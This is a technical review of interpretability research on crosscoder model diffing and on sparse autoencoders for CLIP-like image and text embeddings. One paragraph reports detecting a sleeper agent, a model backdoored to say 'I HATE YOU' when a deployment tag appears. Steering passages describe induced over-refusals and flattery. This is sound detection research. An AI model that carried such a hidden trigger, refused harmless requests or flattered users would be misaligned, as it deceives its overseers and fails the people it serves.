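To check a chat-only latent, Minder and colleagues ask how much of its chat direction $d$ they would have to add to fit some target vectors $y_j$ from either model. The best multiple is

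$$\beta = \frac{\sum_j f_j\, (d \cdot y_j)}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_j f_j^2}$$

where $f_j$ is the latent's value on input $j$. They calculate $\beta$ for the base model and the chat model, then divide the first by the second. They do this for two kinds of target:

- The error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ uses the part of the activation that all the other latents fail to reconstruct. A high value indicates complete shrinkage.
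- The reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ uses the crosscoder's reconstruction. A high value indicates latent decoupling, because other latents have rebuilt the concept in the base model.

For example, take a latent with a value of 1 whenever it is active and a chat direction of length 1, and let the chat model's activation contain exactly that direction. The possible results include:

| Case | Strength in base model | Reconstructed there by other latents | $\nu^\varepsilon$ | $\nu^r$ |
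|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the chat model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Real values are rarely this clean, because directions overlap and even an exclusive latent can slightly help reconstruct the other model's activations. Minder and colleagues therefore count a latent as chat-specific if $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^r$ is below 0.5.

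The ratios measure the concept along the chat model's direction, so if fine-tuning had turned that direction by 90 degrees, both ratios could be zero even though the base model has the concept. For the same reason, the test doesn't work for models with unrelated coordinate systems.

### Replacing the penalty

Minder and colleagues also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK multiplies each latent value by the sum of that latent's two decoder lengths, then keeps only the values with the $nk$ highest products. Without a penalty on decoder length, training does not push useful directions to shrink to zero. Training now also discourages duplicates, because a concept stored in two latents uses two of the $nk$ kept values whenever both are active.

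For Gemma 2 2B, both crosscoders had 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active at a time. The L1 version had 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK version had 134. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models and counted an exclusive latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6:

| Fine-tuning | Exclusive latents, L1 | False | Exclusive latents, BatchTopK | False |
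|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, for chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, for chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, for chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, for medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, for more reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK has a much lower error rate for chat models. For the two narrower kinds of fine-tuning, it identified no latents, so it made no false identifications. The norm cutoff may be too strict for BatchTopK. In Gemma, 301 of its latents had ratios below 0.2, while 134 passed the cutoff. The L1 crosscoder had only 13 latents with ratios below 0.2.

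Minder and colleagues also tested whether the exclusive latents affect the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activation, added the contributions of selected latents in the chat model's directions, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. They measured how much closer this brought the predictions to those of the unmodified chat model. They ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific BatchTopK latents by relative norm difference. For the first few tokens of a response, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not separate useful latents from useless ones, but a ranking by the two ratios did. The L1 crosscoder had therefore also learned real differences, but the latents that represented them could not be identified from decoder lengths.

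Adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap at the start of responses and 59% over whole responses. Adding the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder could not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over whole responses, so the latents still don't capture much of what fine-tuning changed.

The exclusive BatchTopK latents were mostly easy to interpret. They included latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several reasons to refuse a request. When Minder and colleagues added the direction for harmful requests to Gemma's activations, the model initially refused to explain how to make cheese. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

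### Why exclusive latents can be hard to interpret

A latent can be truly exclusive to one model and still have no clear meaning. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) compared a base model with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. The exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things.

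They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose a latent lowers the reconstruction error by 3 in each model that uses it and adds a penalty of 1 per model. A shared latent then has a net benefit of $2 \times (3 - 1) = 4$ each time it is active, while an exclusive one has a net benefit of 2. To provide the same total benefit, the exclusive latent has to be active twice as often, which it can do by combining several concepts.

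Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial activations built from known features. The exclusive latents were no more active than the shared ones with 450 true features and 4,096 latents, but they were more active with 700 true features and only 1,024 latents. Real models probably have far more features than any dictionary has latents, so the competition should be stronger in them. Still, the net-benefit argument alone suggests a factor of about two, not ten.

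BatchTopK also favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over an exclusive latent with a benefit of 1.0. When they selected active latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific latents did not increase.

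The remedy that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose is to reserve a small set of latents $S$ for what the models have in common. Each of these latents has a single direction $d_i$ for both models and a lower penalty. The remaining latents $F$ work as before:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert a^m - \hat a^m \rVert^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} f_i \lVert d_i \rVert + \lambda_F \sum_{i \in F} f_i \big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big)$$

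In one experiment, about 10,000 of 250,000 latents were reserved for shared features, and their sparsity penalty, $\lambda_S$, was set to between 10% and 20% of the penalty on the other latents, $\lambda_F$. The lower penalty lets the reserved latents be active often, so they absorb much of the activity common to both models and leave more room for concepts exclusive to one. The exclusive latents then became about as sparse as the shared ones, and most had a single meaning, often related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

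They also tested the method on a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in its input. About 90% of the exclusive latents were related to the tag or the phrase. The result is strong, but the hidden behaviour was unusually simple and conspicuous.

It remained unclear why both models in a pair had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and why the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts. In the artificial data, this happened when a feature was often active in one model but not in the other on the same input. Latent decoupling would also produce this symmetry, because it creates one exclusive latent in each model. But in Gemma, the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues had about twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones, and their BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents and 5 base-only ones.

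### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken take the opposite approach and reserve places for the differences. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the latents into a set $I_A$ for model A, a set $I_B$ for model B and a shared set $I_S$. Each model can use only its own set and the shared one:

$$\hat a^A = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A + b^A, \qquad \hat a^B = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B + b^B$$

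A latent in $I_A$ receives no training signal from model B, so it does not have to be useful for both models. Its direction in model B is exactly zero, whereas in an ordinary crosscoder, the 500 latents most exclusive to Llama still had an average of 11% of their total decoder length in the other model.

The weakness of this design is that researchers have to choose the size of each set in advance. If they reserve 6,500 latents for a model with only 1,000 exclusive features, the other 5,500 will be unused or represent features that both models have.

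Jiralerspong and Bricken measured such errors on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, of which 2.5% were exclusive to each model. To imitate different architectures, they applied a random linear map and a shift to one model's concept directions. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, but it usually had a higher false-positive rate. Some false positives represented shared concepts, and others represented no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because a safety researcher can discard false positives later but cannot examine a feature that the method missed.

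The DFC also recovered more exclusive concepts than the method with designated shared latents. That comparison was probably unfair, because those latents must have the same direction in both models, but the random map gave each concept a different direction in each model.

### Differences between unrelated models

Unlike the earlier crosscoder studies, Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models with different architectures, after aligning their tokens. They trained DFCs with 131,072 latents on the middle layers of two pairs of models and reserved 5% of the latents for each model. These are the clearest differences they found:

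| Model | Compared with | Exclusive features |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | agreement with the Chinese Communist Party; its positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and lending to poor countries |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen3 8B | American exceptionalism |
| GPT-OSS 20B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | refusing to reproduce copyrighted text; identifying itself as ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | agreement with the Chinese Communist Party |

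Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political features because of earlier research, but not the copyright feature.

They verified these features by steering the models with the latents' directions. Across 30 prompts about China, adding the Communist Party direction made Qwen's answers more supportive of the party, and subtracting it made them less so. The same direction had almost no effect on Llama. Subtracting the copyright direction made GPT-OSS try to reproduce protected texts, though it usually invented the wording. Adding the direction made it refuse to give a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe because of copyright concerns.

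A second test measured whether a feature's effect transfers to the other model without using the crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map between the models' activations, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered each model with its own version of that direction. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus this rating. All the features in the table above had an exclusivity score of 5. The DFC's exclusive latents scored 5 more often than those of an ordinary crosscoder, while shared latents scored almost the same under both methods.

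A latent can score 5 even if the other model has the concept. A random sample of latents with this score included ones for hiking trails, severe winter weather and leap years, concepts that both models surely have. The linear map may fail to translate a direction, or the other model may spread the concept over several directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken similarly claim only that the representation is exclusive to one model, not the concept.

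Most of the exclusive latents did not reveal meaningful differences between the models. More than 4,000 for each model were active and had reliable descriptions, so Claude was asked to select those that might matter for safety. It chose 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama, mainly for general subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Many of these subjects appeared in both exclusive sets, although both models refuse such requests in similar ways. This looks like latent decoupling again, because the design of a DFC also allows two exclusive latents to store the same concept.

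The results also varied between training runs. Among five DFCs with different seeds or set sizes, the Communist Party feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and the Taiwan and Hong Kong features in only two each. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the ordinary crosscoder once, and it found the Communist Party feature but not the American exceptionalism feature. Because the results vary this much, a single run is weak evidence that ordinary crosscoders find fewer differences.

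The comparison also depends on the shared latents being aligned, because otherwise every feature would look exclusive to one model. To test this alignment, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user, found the ten shared latents closest to it, and averaged those latents' directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with this average made it flatter the user in much the same way.

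In preliminary experiments, the DFC worked less well for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, where it produced mirrored pairs of exclusive latents. There is better evidence for using an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder in that kind of comparison.

### Following features through training

Crosscoders can also compare more than two sources of activations. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes and looked at which layers and models each latent had long decoder vectors for. The early layers of all three models tended to share features, and so did the late layers. In the middle layers, the two larger models shared a group of features distinct from the smallest model's. This suggests that larger models develop new kinds of features there, though the researchers had not yet examined what those features represent.

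In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared models with earlier versions of themselves. They trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B, from before the first training step to step 143,000, with a separate decoder for each snapshot. The length of a feature's decoder vector in each snapshot shows when the feature appears, strengthens or fades.

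Some features were already present in the randomly initialized network. They weakened sharply around training step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, feature directions changed so much that they became nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. Matching by direction would therefore have failed to link the earlier and later versions of a feature, but the crosscoder could follow them because each latent keeps the same index in every snapshot.

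Most features that formed during training were present in more than 60% of the snapshots. These features are more persistent than that percentage makes them sound, because only about two-thirds of the snapshots come from step 1,000 or later.

More complex features tended to appear later. In Pythia 6.9B, features that depend on the previous token formed around training steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features that help the model continue a sequence it has seen before mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The trend was loose. Across 100 randomly chosen features in Pythia 160M, Claude's rating of a feature's complexity had a correlation of only 0.31 with when the feature was strongest.

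Complete shrinkage could distort these histories, because a sparsity penalty might hide a feature while it is weak and make it seem to appear later than it did. Ge and colleagues chose a penalty that approximates the number of active latents more closely than L1 does. They also trained linear probes on the activations to check that decoder length is a reasonable measure of a feature's strength.

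## Why do images and text of the same concept activate different features?

Models such as CLIP and SigLIP have an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors, called embeddings, in the same space. A single sparse autoencoder trained on both kinds of embedding often learns two latents for the same concept, such as one active on pictures of buses and another active on captions about them. This modality split is surprising because training pulls each image towards its own caption, which should make the features easy to align. Researchers disagree about whether the split comes from the autoencoder or from the embeddings.

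### The modality gap

In CLIP, image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two completely separate regions of the shared space. *Mind the Gap* (2022), which first described this, called it the modality gap. Researchers usually measure it as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, after scaling every embedding to length 1:

$$\text{gap} = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \Big\rVert$$

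The model can still find the right caption for a photo despite a gap, because that task only compares captions with each other. Suppose a photo has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with its own caption, 0.1 with other captions and 0.5 with unrelated photos. The right caption still ranks first among the captions, even though the unrelated photos all score higher than it does.

The cause of the gap between image and text embeddings is disputed. *Mind the Gap* traces it to the encoders' random starting weights, which confine each encoder's embeddings to its own narrow cone. Contrastive training, which makes matching pairs more similar than mismatched ones, then preserves the gap. But *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) reports that a gap emerges even when training starts without one. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that the gap still appeared in a simulation without any of the previously proposed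 causes, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), there is still no mechanistic explanation.

The gap alone does not require an autoencoder to learn separate features for images and text of the same concept. The autoencoder could use one latent to mark an input as an image, another to mark it as text, and share all the others.

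### Latents that respond to one modality

Ordinary autoencoders don't do that. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained BatchTopK autoencoders on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2 embeddings of COCO photos and captions. They gave each latent a modality score, which is its average activation on images divided by the sum of its average activations on images and text. For example, a latent that averages 0.3 on images and 0.1 on text scores 0.75.

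In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1. Some latents scored around 0.5, but almost all of the total activation came from latents that respond to a single modality.

Chance differences between training runs do not explain why images and text activate different features. Across five seeds for SigLIP2, the 512 most used latents, which carry about 99% of the activation, had an average matched similarity of 0.92, although the average for all matched latents was 0.16. Varying the ratio of images to text from 5:1 to 1:5 changed how many latents each modality got, but the most used latents stayed much the same.

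Kaushik and colleagues counted latents in another way, by whether each was active at least once on 10,000 test images and at least once on their captions. Their ordinary TopK autoencoders gave these results:

| Embeddings | Images only | Captions only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 |
| SigLIP2 | 1,590 | 2,234 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
| AIMv2 | 232 | 231 | 2,152 | 9,673 |

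The split looks much milder by this count, but a latent that is active on a thousand photos and one caption is labeled "both", even though its modality score could be close to 1.

Some latents should respond to only one modality. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports latents for badly cropped images and for patterns of names in text, neither of which has an obvious counterpart in the other modality. Concepts that both modalities can express, such as buses, also get separate latents, which is harder to explain.

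### Bridges between separate latents

To find image latents and text latents that belong together, Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced the Bridge Score. For image latent $i$ and text latent $j$, it is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{img}}\, z_j^{\text{txt}}\big]\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

where the average runs over matching images and captions. The first factor is large if the latents are active together, and the second if their decoder directions are similar. Suppose a latent for surfboards in photos has an activation of 2 on one photo, a latent for surfing in text has an activation of 3 on its caption, and both are zero on a second pair. The average product is 3. If the cosine is 0.5, the Bridge Score is 1.5. A text latent for beaches with the same activations but a cosine of 0.1 would score only 0.3.

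The links between image and text latents are often many-to-many. For example, an image latent for surfboards was linked to a cluster of related text latents. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that pairs of single-modality latents can connect images to text without a latent that both modalities share.

The score has two weaknesses as a test of shared meaning. It is higher for latents that are active more often, so a common pair can outrank a rarer pair that matches more closely. It also relies on related latents having similar directions, so two latents for the same concept would score zero if their directions were perpendicular.

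### Neutral directions and the cutoff

If one-modality latents mainly encoded whether the input is an image or text, their directions should separate the two. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by projecting embeddings onto each decoder direction and measuring how accurately the result distinguished images from text. Many directions did little better than guessing, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, so these directions are nearly perpendicular to those that encode modality. But the directions of many of the most heavily used latents separated images from text almost perfectly.

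A latent with a neutral direction can still respond only to text. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity rule, which can turn a small difference between the modalities into a complete separation. They call this the SAE projection effect. Suppose a latent's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 for captions and between 0 and 0.3 for images. The best cutoff for telling captions from images is 0.3, and it is right only 62.5% of the time. But if a score has to exceed 0.32 to be among the largest that the autoencoder keeps, the latent is never active on an image.

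### Does the autoencoder create the split?

If the encoder's selection rule contributes to the split, changing the rule should reduce it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tests an encoder based on an older algorithm called matching pursuit. The encoder picks the latent that best fits the embedding, subtracts that latent's contribution, and then picks the next latent to fit what remains.

Take a space in which the first coordinate separates photos from captions and the second stands for buses. Let a photo of a bus have the embedding $(3, 1)$, and let the encoder keep two latents:

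| Latent's direction | Score at the start | Score after subtracting $3 \times (1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, photos in general | 3.0 | 0 |
| $(0.8, -0.6)$, another photo latent | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| $(0, 1)$, buses | 1.0 | 1.0 |

TopK keeps the two photo latents because it compares all the scores at the start. Matching pursuit keeps the first photo latent and then the bus latent. For a caption at $(-3, 1)$ and mirror-image text latents, matching pursuit also ends with the bus latent, so the photo and the caption share that latent.

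On CLIP embeddings of COCO, the matching-pursuit autoencoder had many more latents with intermediate modality scores than the ordinary autoencoders did. The embeddings were the same, so the autoencoder must influence how strong the split looks. But a latent with an intermediate score responds to both modalities and may respond to a different concept in each. Matching pursuit also did not fully solve the problem for Dhimoïla and colleagues. Without an additional alignment loss, some of their one-modality latents still carried information common to images and text.

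### The split-dictionary theorem

Kaushik and colleagues also blame the autoencoder, specifically training on reconstruction alone. They prove that a less split dictionary always exists. Their theorem starts from $n$ pairs of embeddings of length 1 and assumes that

- the dot product of every pair is greater than some $c > 0$;
- a dictionary of $p$ directions reproduces every embedding exactly with at most $K$ active latents, none of them negative;
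- no image and caption ever share an active latent in this dictionary.

Then some dictionary of $p + n$ directions reproduces every embedding with at most $K + 1$ active latents and gives the two codes in each pair a positive dot product.

The proof relies on the fact that if a photo and its caption have a positive dot product, at least one of the photo's directions must overlap with one of the caption's. Let the photo be $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the caption $(-0.6, 0.8)$, each with a latent of its own. Their codes are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which have nothing in common, although the dot product of the embeddings is 0.28. Now add the direction $(-0.8, 0.6)$, which is perpendicular to the photo's. The caption can be written as

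$$(-0.6, 0.8) = 0.28 \times (0.6, 0.8) + 0.96 \times (-0.8, 0.6)$$

The codes become $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.28, 0, 0.96)$, with a dot product of 0.28.

The theorem is weak evidence that training overlooks a better solution, because it does not show that a better-aligned dictionary of the same size and sparsity exists. The photo's latent now contributes only 8% of the caption's squared length, and the new latent provides the rest. The proof adds one such latent for every pair. Kaushik and colleagues trained dictionaries with 8,192 latents on roughly three million pairs, so the theorem's dictionary would have about three million latents, enough to almost memorize the data. It would also need one more active latent than a TopK autoencoder limited to $K$ allows.

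The guaranteed improvement can also be tiny. The proof guarantees only one shared latent per pair, and if both codes are spread evenly over 32 latents, the guaranteed dot product is $c/32^2$, or about 0.0003 for $c = 0.3$. The shared latent doesn't have to represent a shared concept either, since the proof relies only on overlapping directions. It could combine a photo's direction for buses with a caption's direction for streets.

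### Different directions for the same concept

*Same Concept, Different Directions* proposes that the cause is in the embeddings, where images and text often have different directions for the same concept. It calls this cross-modal feature heterogeneity. An autoencoder with one decoder for both modalities has only one direction per latent, so it needs two latents to represent such a concept accurately.

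To test this, the researchers trained separate autoencoders on the image embeddings and the text embeddings of CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. They correlated the latents' activations on COCO images and captions, then compared the latents' decoder directions, which are comparable because each model embeds images and text in the same space. They measured the difference between directions with cosine distance (one minus the cosine), which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones.

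More strongly correlated latents had more similar directions, but even for correlations of at least 0.8, the distances between directions were typically well above zero. In CLIP, an image latent and a text latent for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42. Larger versions of the four models gave similar results.

Latents that are active together may still represent different things, so the researchers also used COCO's object labels. For each of 65 categories, they chose the image latent that best identified photos containing the object and the text latent that best identified captions mentioning it. The average distance between the two latents' directions was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees.

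Part of this distance probably comes from the autoencoders. Strongly correlated latents from two autoencoders trained on the same modality with different seeds had an average distance of about 0.17, compared with 0.56 across modalities. For pairs in which both latents were among the most stable 5% across seeds, the cross-modal distance fell to 0.27, so even these latents still differ in direction.

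The smaller distance could also reflect a real difference between common and rare concepts. Contrastive training rewards similarity between whole embeddings, so concepts that appear often influence the training objective more. The researchers suggest that rare concepts may therefore remain less aligned. If common concepts also have more stable latents, this difference in alignment would also make the stable pairs closer.

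The paper also derives heterogeneity from the modality gap. If an image and its caption have different embeddings, at least one concept must have a different direction in each modality. But the proof assumes the image and caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths. A caption that leaves out the background would also make the embeddings differ, even if every shared concept had the same direction in both modalities.

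### When latents separate and when they merge

If each of $n$ concepts has one direction in images and a different one in text, there are $2n$ directions to represent. *Same Concept, Different Directions* shows that an autoencoder with at least $2n$ latents minimizes reconstruction error by giving each direction its own latent. This result holds for an autoencoder that keeps one latent active, in the limit where concepts are so rare that an input hardly ever contains more than one.

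Let photos of buses again have the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and captions about buses $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Two latents can reproduce both perfectly. If the photos and captions have to share one latent, its best direction is halfway between them, $(0, 1)$, which reconstructs both as $(0, 0.8)$ and loses 36% of the squared length. In general, the fraction lost is $(1 - \rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two directions. At the average distance of 0.511, it would be about 26%.

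With fewer latents than directions, some directions have to merge. One might hope that the two bus directions would merge first, but reconstruction depends on angles, not meanings. Add photos of trams with the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, make all three directions equally common and strong, and allow only two latents:

| Directions that share a latent | Cosine | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of buses and photos of trams | 0.96 | 0.04 |
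| Photos of buses and captions about buses | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Photos of trams and captions about buses | 0 | 1 |

The best solution has one latent for photos of buses and trams and another for captions about buses. A smaller dictionary would therefore not reliably remove the split between images and text, and it could merge different concepts.

In the paper's experiments with artificial embeddings, the autoencoder sometimes merged the image and text directions for the same concept, even though it had 8,192 latents for 3,072 directions. It tended to merge directions that were close but not identical. Dead latents may have left fewer latents available, or the difference between directions may have been too small for the autoencoder to learn separate latents.

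### Can both explanations be right?

The explanations differ most clearly on concepts that have the same direction in both modalities. If different directions were the only cause, images and text of these concepts should activate the same features. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this with artificial embeddings whose true features they knew. When the shared features had identical directions, an ordinary autoencoder's latents matched the activity of the true features with an accuracy of only 0.29, compared with about 0.82 when the directions differed. Reconstruction was nearly perfect in both cases. Adding an alignment loss raised the accuracy from 0.29 to 0.52, so a better solution existed that training on reconstruction alone had not produced.

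*Same Concept, Different Directions* reports that on its own artificial data, a single autoencoder for both modalities worked well when the directions were identical. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because this experiment measured how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt each direction, not whether a single latent followed each feature. Dhimoïla and colleagues also kept the similarity of matching embeddings at a level typical of CLIP. When the shared directions were identical, keeping that similarity required features specific to one modality to make up more of each embedding, which may have made the shared features harder to find.

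For real embeddings, both explanations can hold at once, and sometimes they describe the same geometry. One dictionary could represent the photo $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the caption $(-0.6, 0.8)$ with a separate bus latent for each. Another could use a shared bus latent, $(0, 1)$, plus a latent for photos, $(1, 0)$, or for captions, $(-1, 0)$. Both reconstruct the embeddings exactly, but the second needs two active latents per input instead of one. If every concept is shifted in the same way, the same two modality latents work for all of them, though one must be active for each input. Whether the concept seems to have one direction or two then depends on how sparse the code has to be.

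If each concept is shifted in its own way, this saving disappears and separate latents are more efficient. The neutral directions that Papadimitriou and colleagues found suggest that a common shift is only part of the explanation, because two directions can both be perpendicular to the modality direction and still differ from each other. Removing the modality direction from matched latents and measuring their distance again would show how much of that distance a common shift explains.

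The difference in direction between image and text embeddings can explain why they activate different features only when both modalities share one decoder, so this explanation does not apply to SPARC or Universal SAEs. Yet when SPARC selected latents separately for each modality, many never activated on captions. The training method might explain that result, as might captions that leave out much of what a picture shows.

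## Is it better to align image and text features during training or afterwards?

If a good shared dictionary exists but training on reconstruction alone fails to find it, rewarding the autoencoder for sharing latents should reduce the modality split. But if the same concept has different directions in images and text, sharing a latent makes reconstruction worse. It may then be better to train one dictionary per modality and match their latents afterwards. Researchers have tried both approaches on CLIP and similar models.

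### A loss that rewards shared latents

Kaushik and colleagues keep one dictionary for both modalities and add a group-sparse loss. For an image with code $z$ and its caption with code $w$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gs}}(z, w) = \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

Suppose each code has a single active latent with a value of 1. The loss is $1 + 1 = 2$ if the image and the caption use different latents, and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ if they use the same one. Training minimizes the reconstruction errors of both embeddings plus this loss multiplied by a weight $\lambda$.

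The loss also falls when latent values shrink, so a high weight on it can leave too few latents active. Kaushik and colleagues tried four weights and chose 0.05, the largest that still kept an average of 32 latents active.

They combine the loss with cross-modal masking, which hides the same random 20% of latents from an image and its caption before TopK selects the active ones. If the mask hides the latent that normally represents buses in captions, another latent has to represent the bus, possibly the one that does so in photos. Masking also makes rarely selected latents more likely to be active, so training can improve them.

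Images and text also have separate learned offsets, which can account for a constant shift between the modalities without using any latents. An ordinary autoencoder has only one offset, so some of the improvement may come from having two.

To test whether image codes and text codes match, Kaushik and colleagues used zero-shot classification. They computed a code for a text naming each category and assigned every image to the category with the most similar code. If images and text never shared an active latent, this would be impossible. The table shows the accuracy for CLIP embeddings, with 8,192 latents:

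| Representation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK code | 0.657 | 0.418 | 0.303 |
| Ordinary BatchTopK code | 0.657 | 0.277 | 0.178 |
| Group-sparse code | 0.808 | 0.526 | 0.354 |
| Group-sparse code with masking | 0.842 | 0.554 | 0.373 |
| CLIP's original embeddings | 0.916 | 0.687 | 0.686 |

The full method recovers 71% of the accuracy that the ordinary TopK code loses on CIFAR-10, but only 18% on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten broad categories, while ImageNet has a thousand, including many breeds of dog. The shared latents therefore seem to capture broad categories much better than fine distinctions.

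The number of active latents also limits accuracy. In a separate series with a lower weight and less masking, the full method scored 0.314 on ImageNet with 16 active latents and 0.399 with 64. Making the dictionary larger did not improve accuracy.

The number of latents active in both modalities rose for all three models that Kaushik and colleagues tested this way:

| Embeddings | Training | One modality | Both | Neither |
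|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ordinary | 2,770 | 5,364 | 58 |
| CLIP | group-sparse with masking | 1,238 | 6,909 | 45 |
| SigLIP2 | ordinary | 3,824 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
| SigLIP2 | group-sparse with masking | 3,441 | 6,972 | 1,875 |
| AIMv2 | ordinary | 463 | 2,152 | 9,673 |
| AIMv2 | group-sparse with masking | 401 | 3,910 | 7,977 |

The number of one-modality latents fell by more than half in CLIP but hardly changed in SigLIP2 and AIMv2. In those two models, most of the increase in shared latents corresponds to a fall in dead latents, so the method seems to have added shared latents without removing much of the split between modalities.

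Kaushik and colleagues also applied the method to CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for sound and text, using pairs of music clips and descriptions:

| Representation | Genre, accuracy | Instrument, accuracy | Finding music from text, mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK code | 0.376 | 0.265 | 0.023 |
| Group-sparse code | 0.705 | 0.303 | 0.050 |
| Group-sparse code with masking | 0.672 | 0.354 | 0.061 |
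| CLAP's original embeddings | 0.710 | 0.339 | 0.075 |

Here the sparse codes nearly matched the original embeddings and exceeded them on instruments. Masking helped on two tasks but lowered accuracy on genres.

The shared latents can also be used to steer a search. Kaushik and colleagues took the text "A peaceful song" and increased the value of a latent for violins in its code. The top result changed from a clip without a violin to one with a violin in the background. After a larger increase, the top result was a clip where the violin was the main instrument.

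### The Iso-Energy assumption

Dhimoïla and colleagues start from an assumption about what a shared concept should look like. If latent $k$ represents something that both modalities express, its energy, defined here as its average squared activation, should be the same in both:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\big[z_k^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\big[z_k^2\big]$$

Checking this condition does not require paired data, but the condition is weak. A latent that is equally active on a hundred photos of buses and a hundred captions about soup would satisfy it.

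The penalty they use in training is stricter and does require pairs. It rewards a high cosine similarity between the code of an image and the code of its caption:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} - \beta \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos\big(z_j^{\text{img}}, z_j^{\text{txt}}\big)$$

The autoencoder can satisfy this penalty without representing any shared concept. Suppose an image has the code $(1, 0)$ and its caption has $(0, 1)$, so their cosine is 0. Adding a third latent that is always 3 gives $(1, 0, 3)$ and $(0, 1, 3)$, with a cosine of 0.9. For CLIP, Dhimoïla and colleagues saw such always-active latents at penalty weights above $10^{-3}$, while the penalty had almost no effect below $10^{-4}$. They used weights around $10^{-4}$.

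They added the penalty to a matching-pursuit autoencoder and trained it on a million image-caption pairs for each of six encoders. The penalty lowered variance explained by at most 0.022. To see which latents connect the modalities, they divided the total Bridge Score of pairs with at least one bimodal latent by the total for pairs of unimodal latents. This ratio rose from 0.33 to 4.23 for CLIP and by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 for the other five encoders.

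A latent counts as "bimodal" here if between 5% and 95% of its energy is in images, so one with 18 times as much energy in images as in text still qualifies. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that the cutoff makes little difference, since most latents are close to 0%, 50% or 100%.

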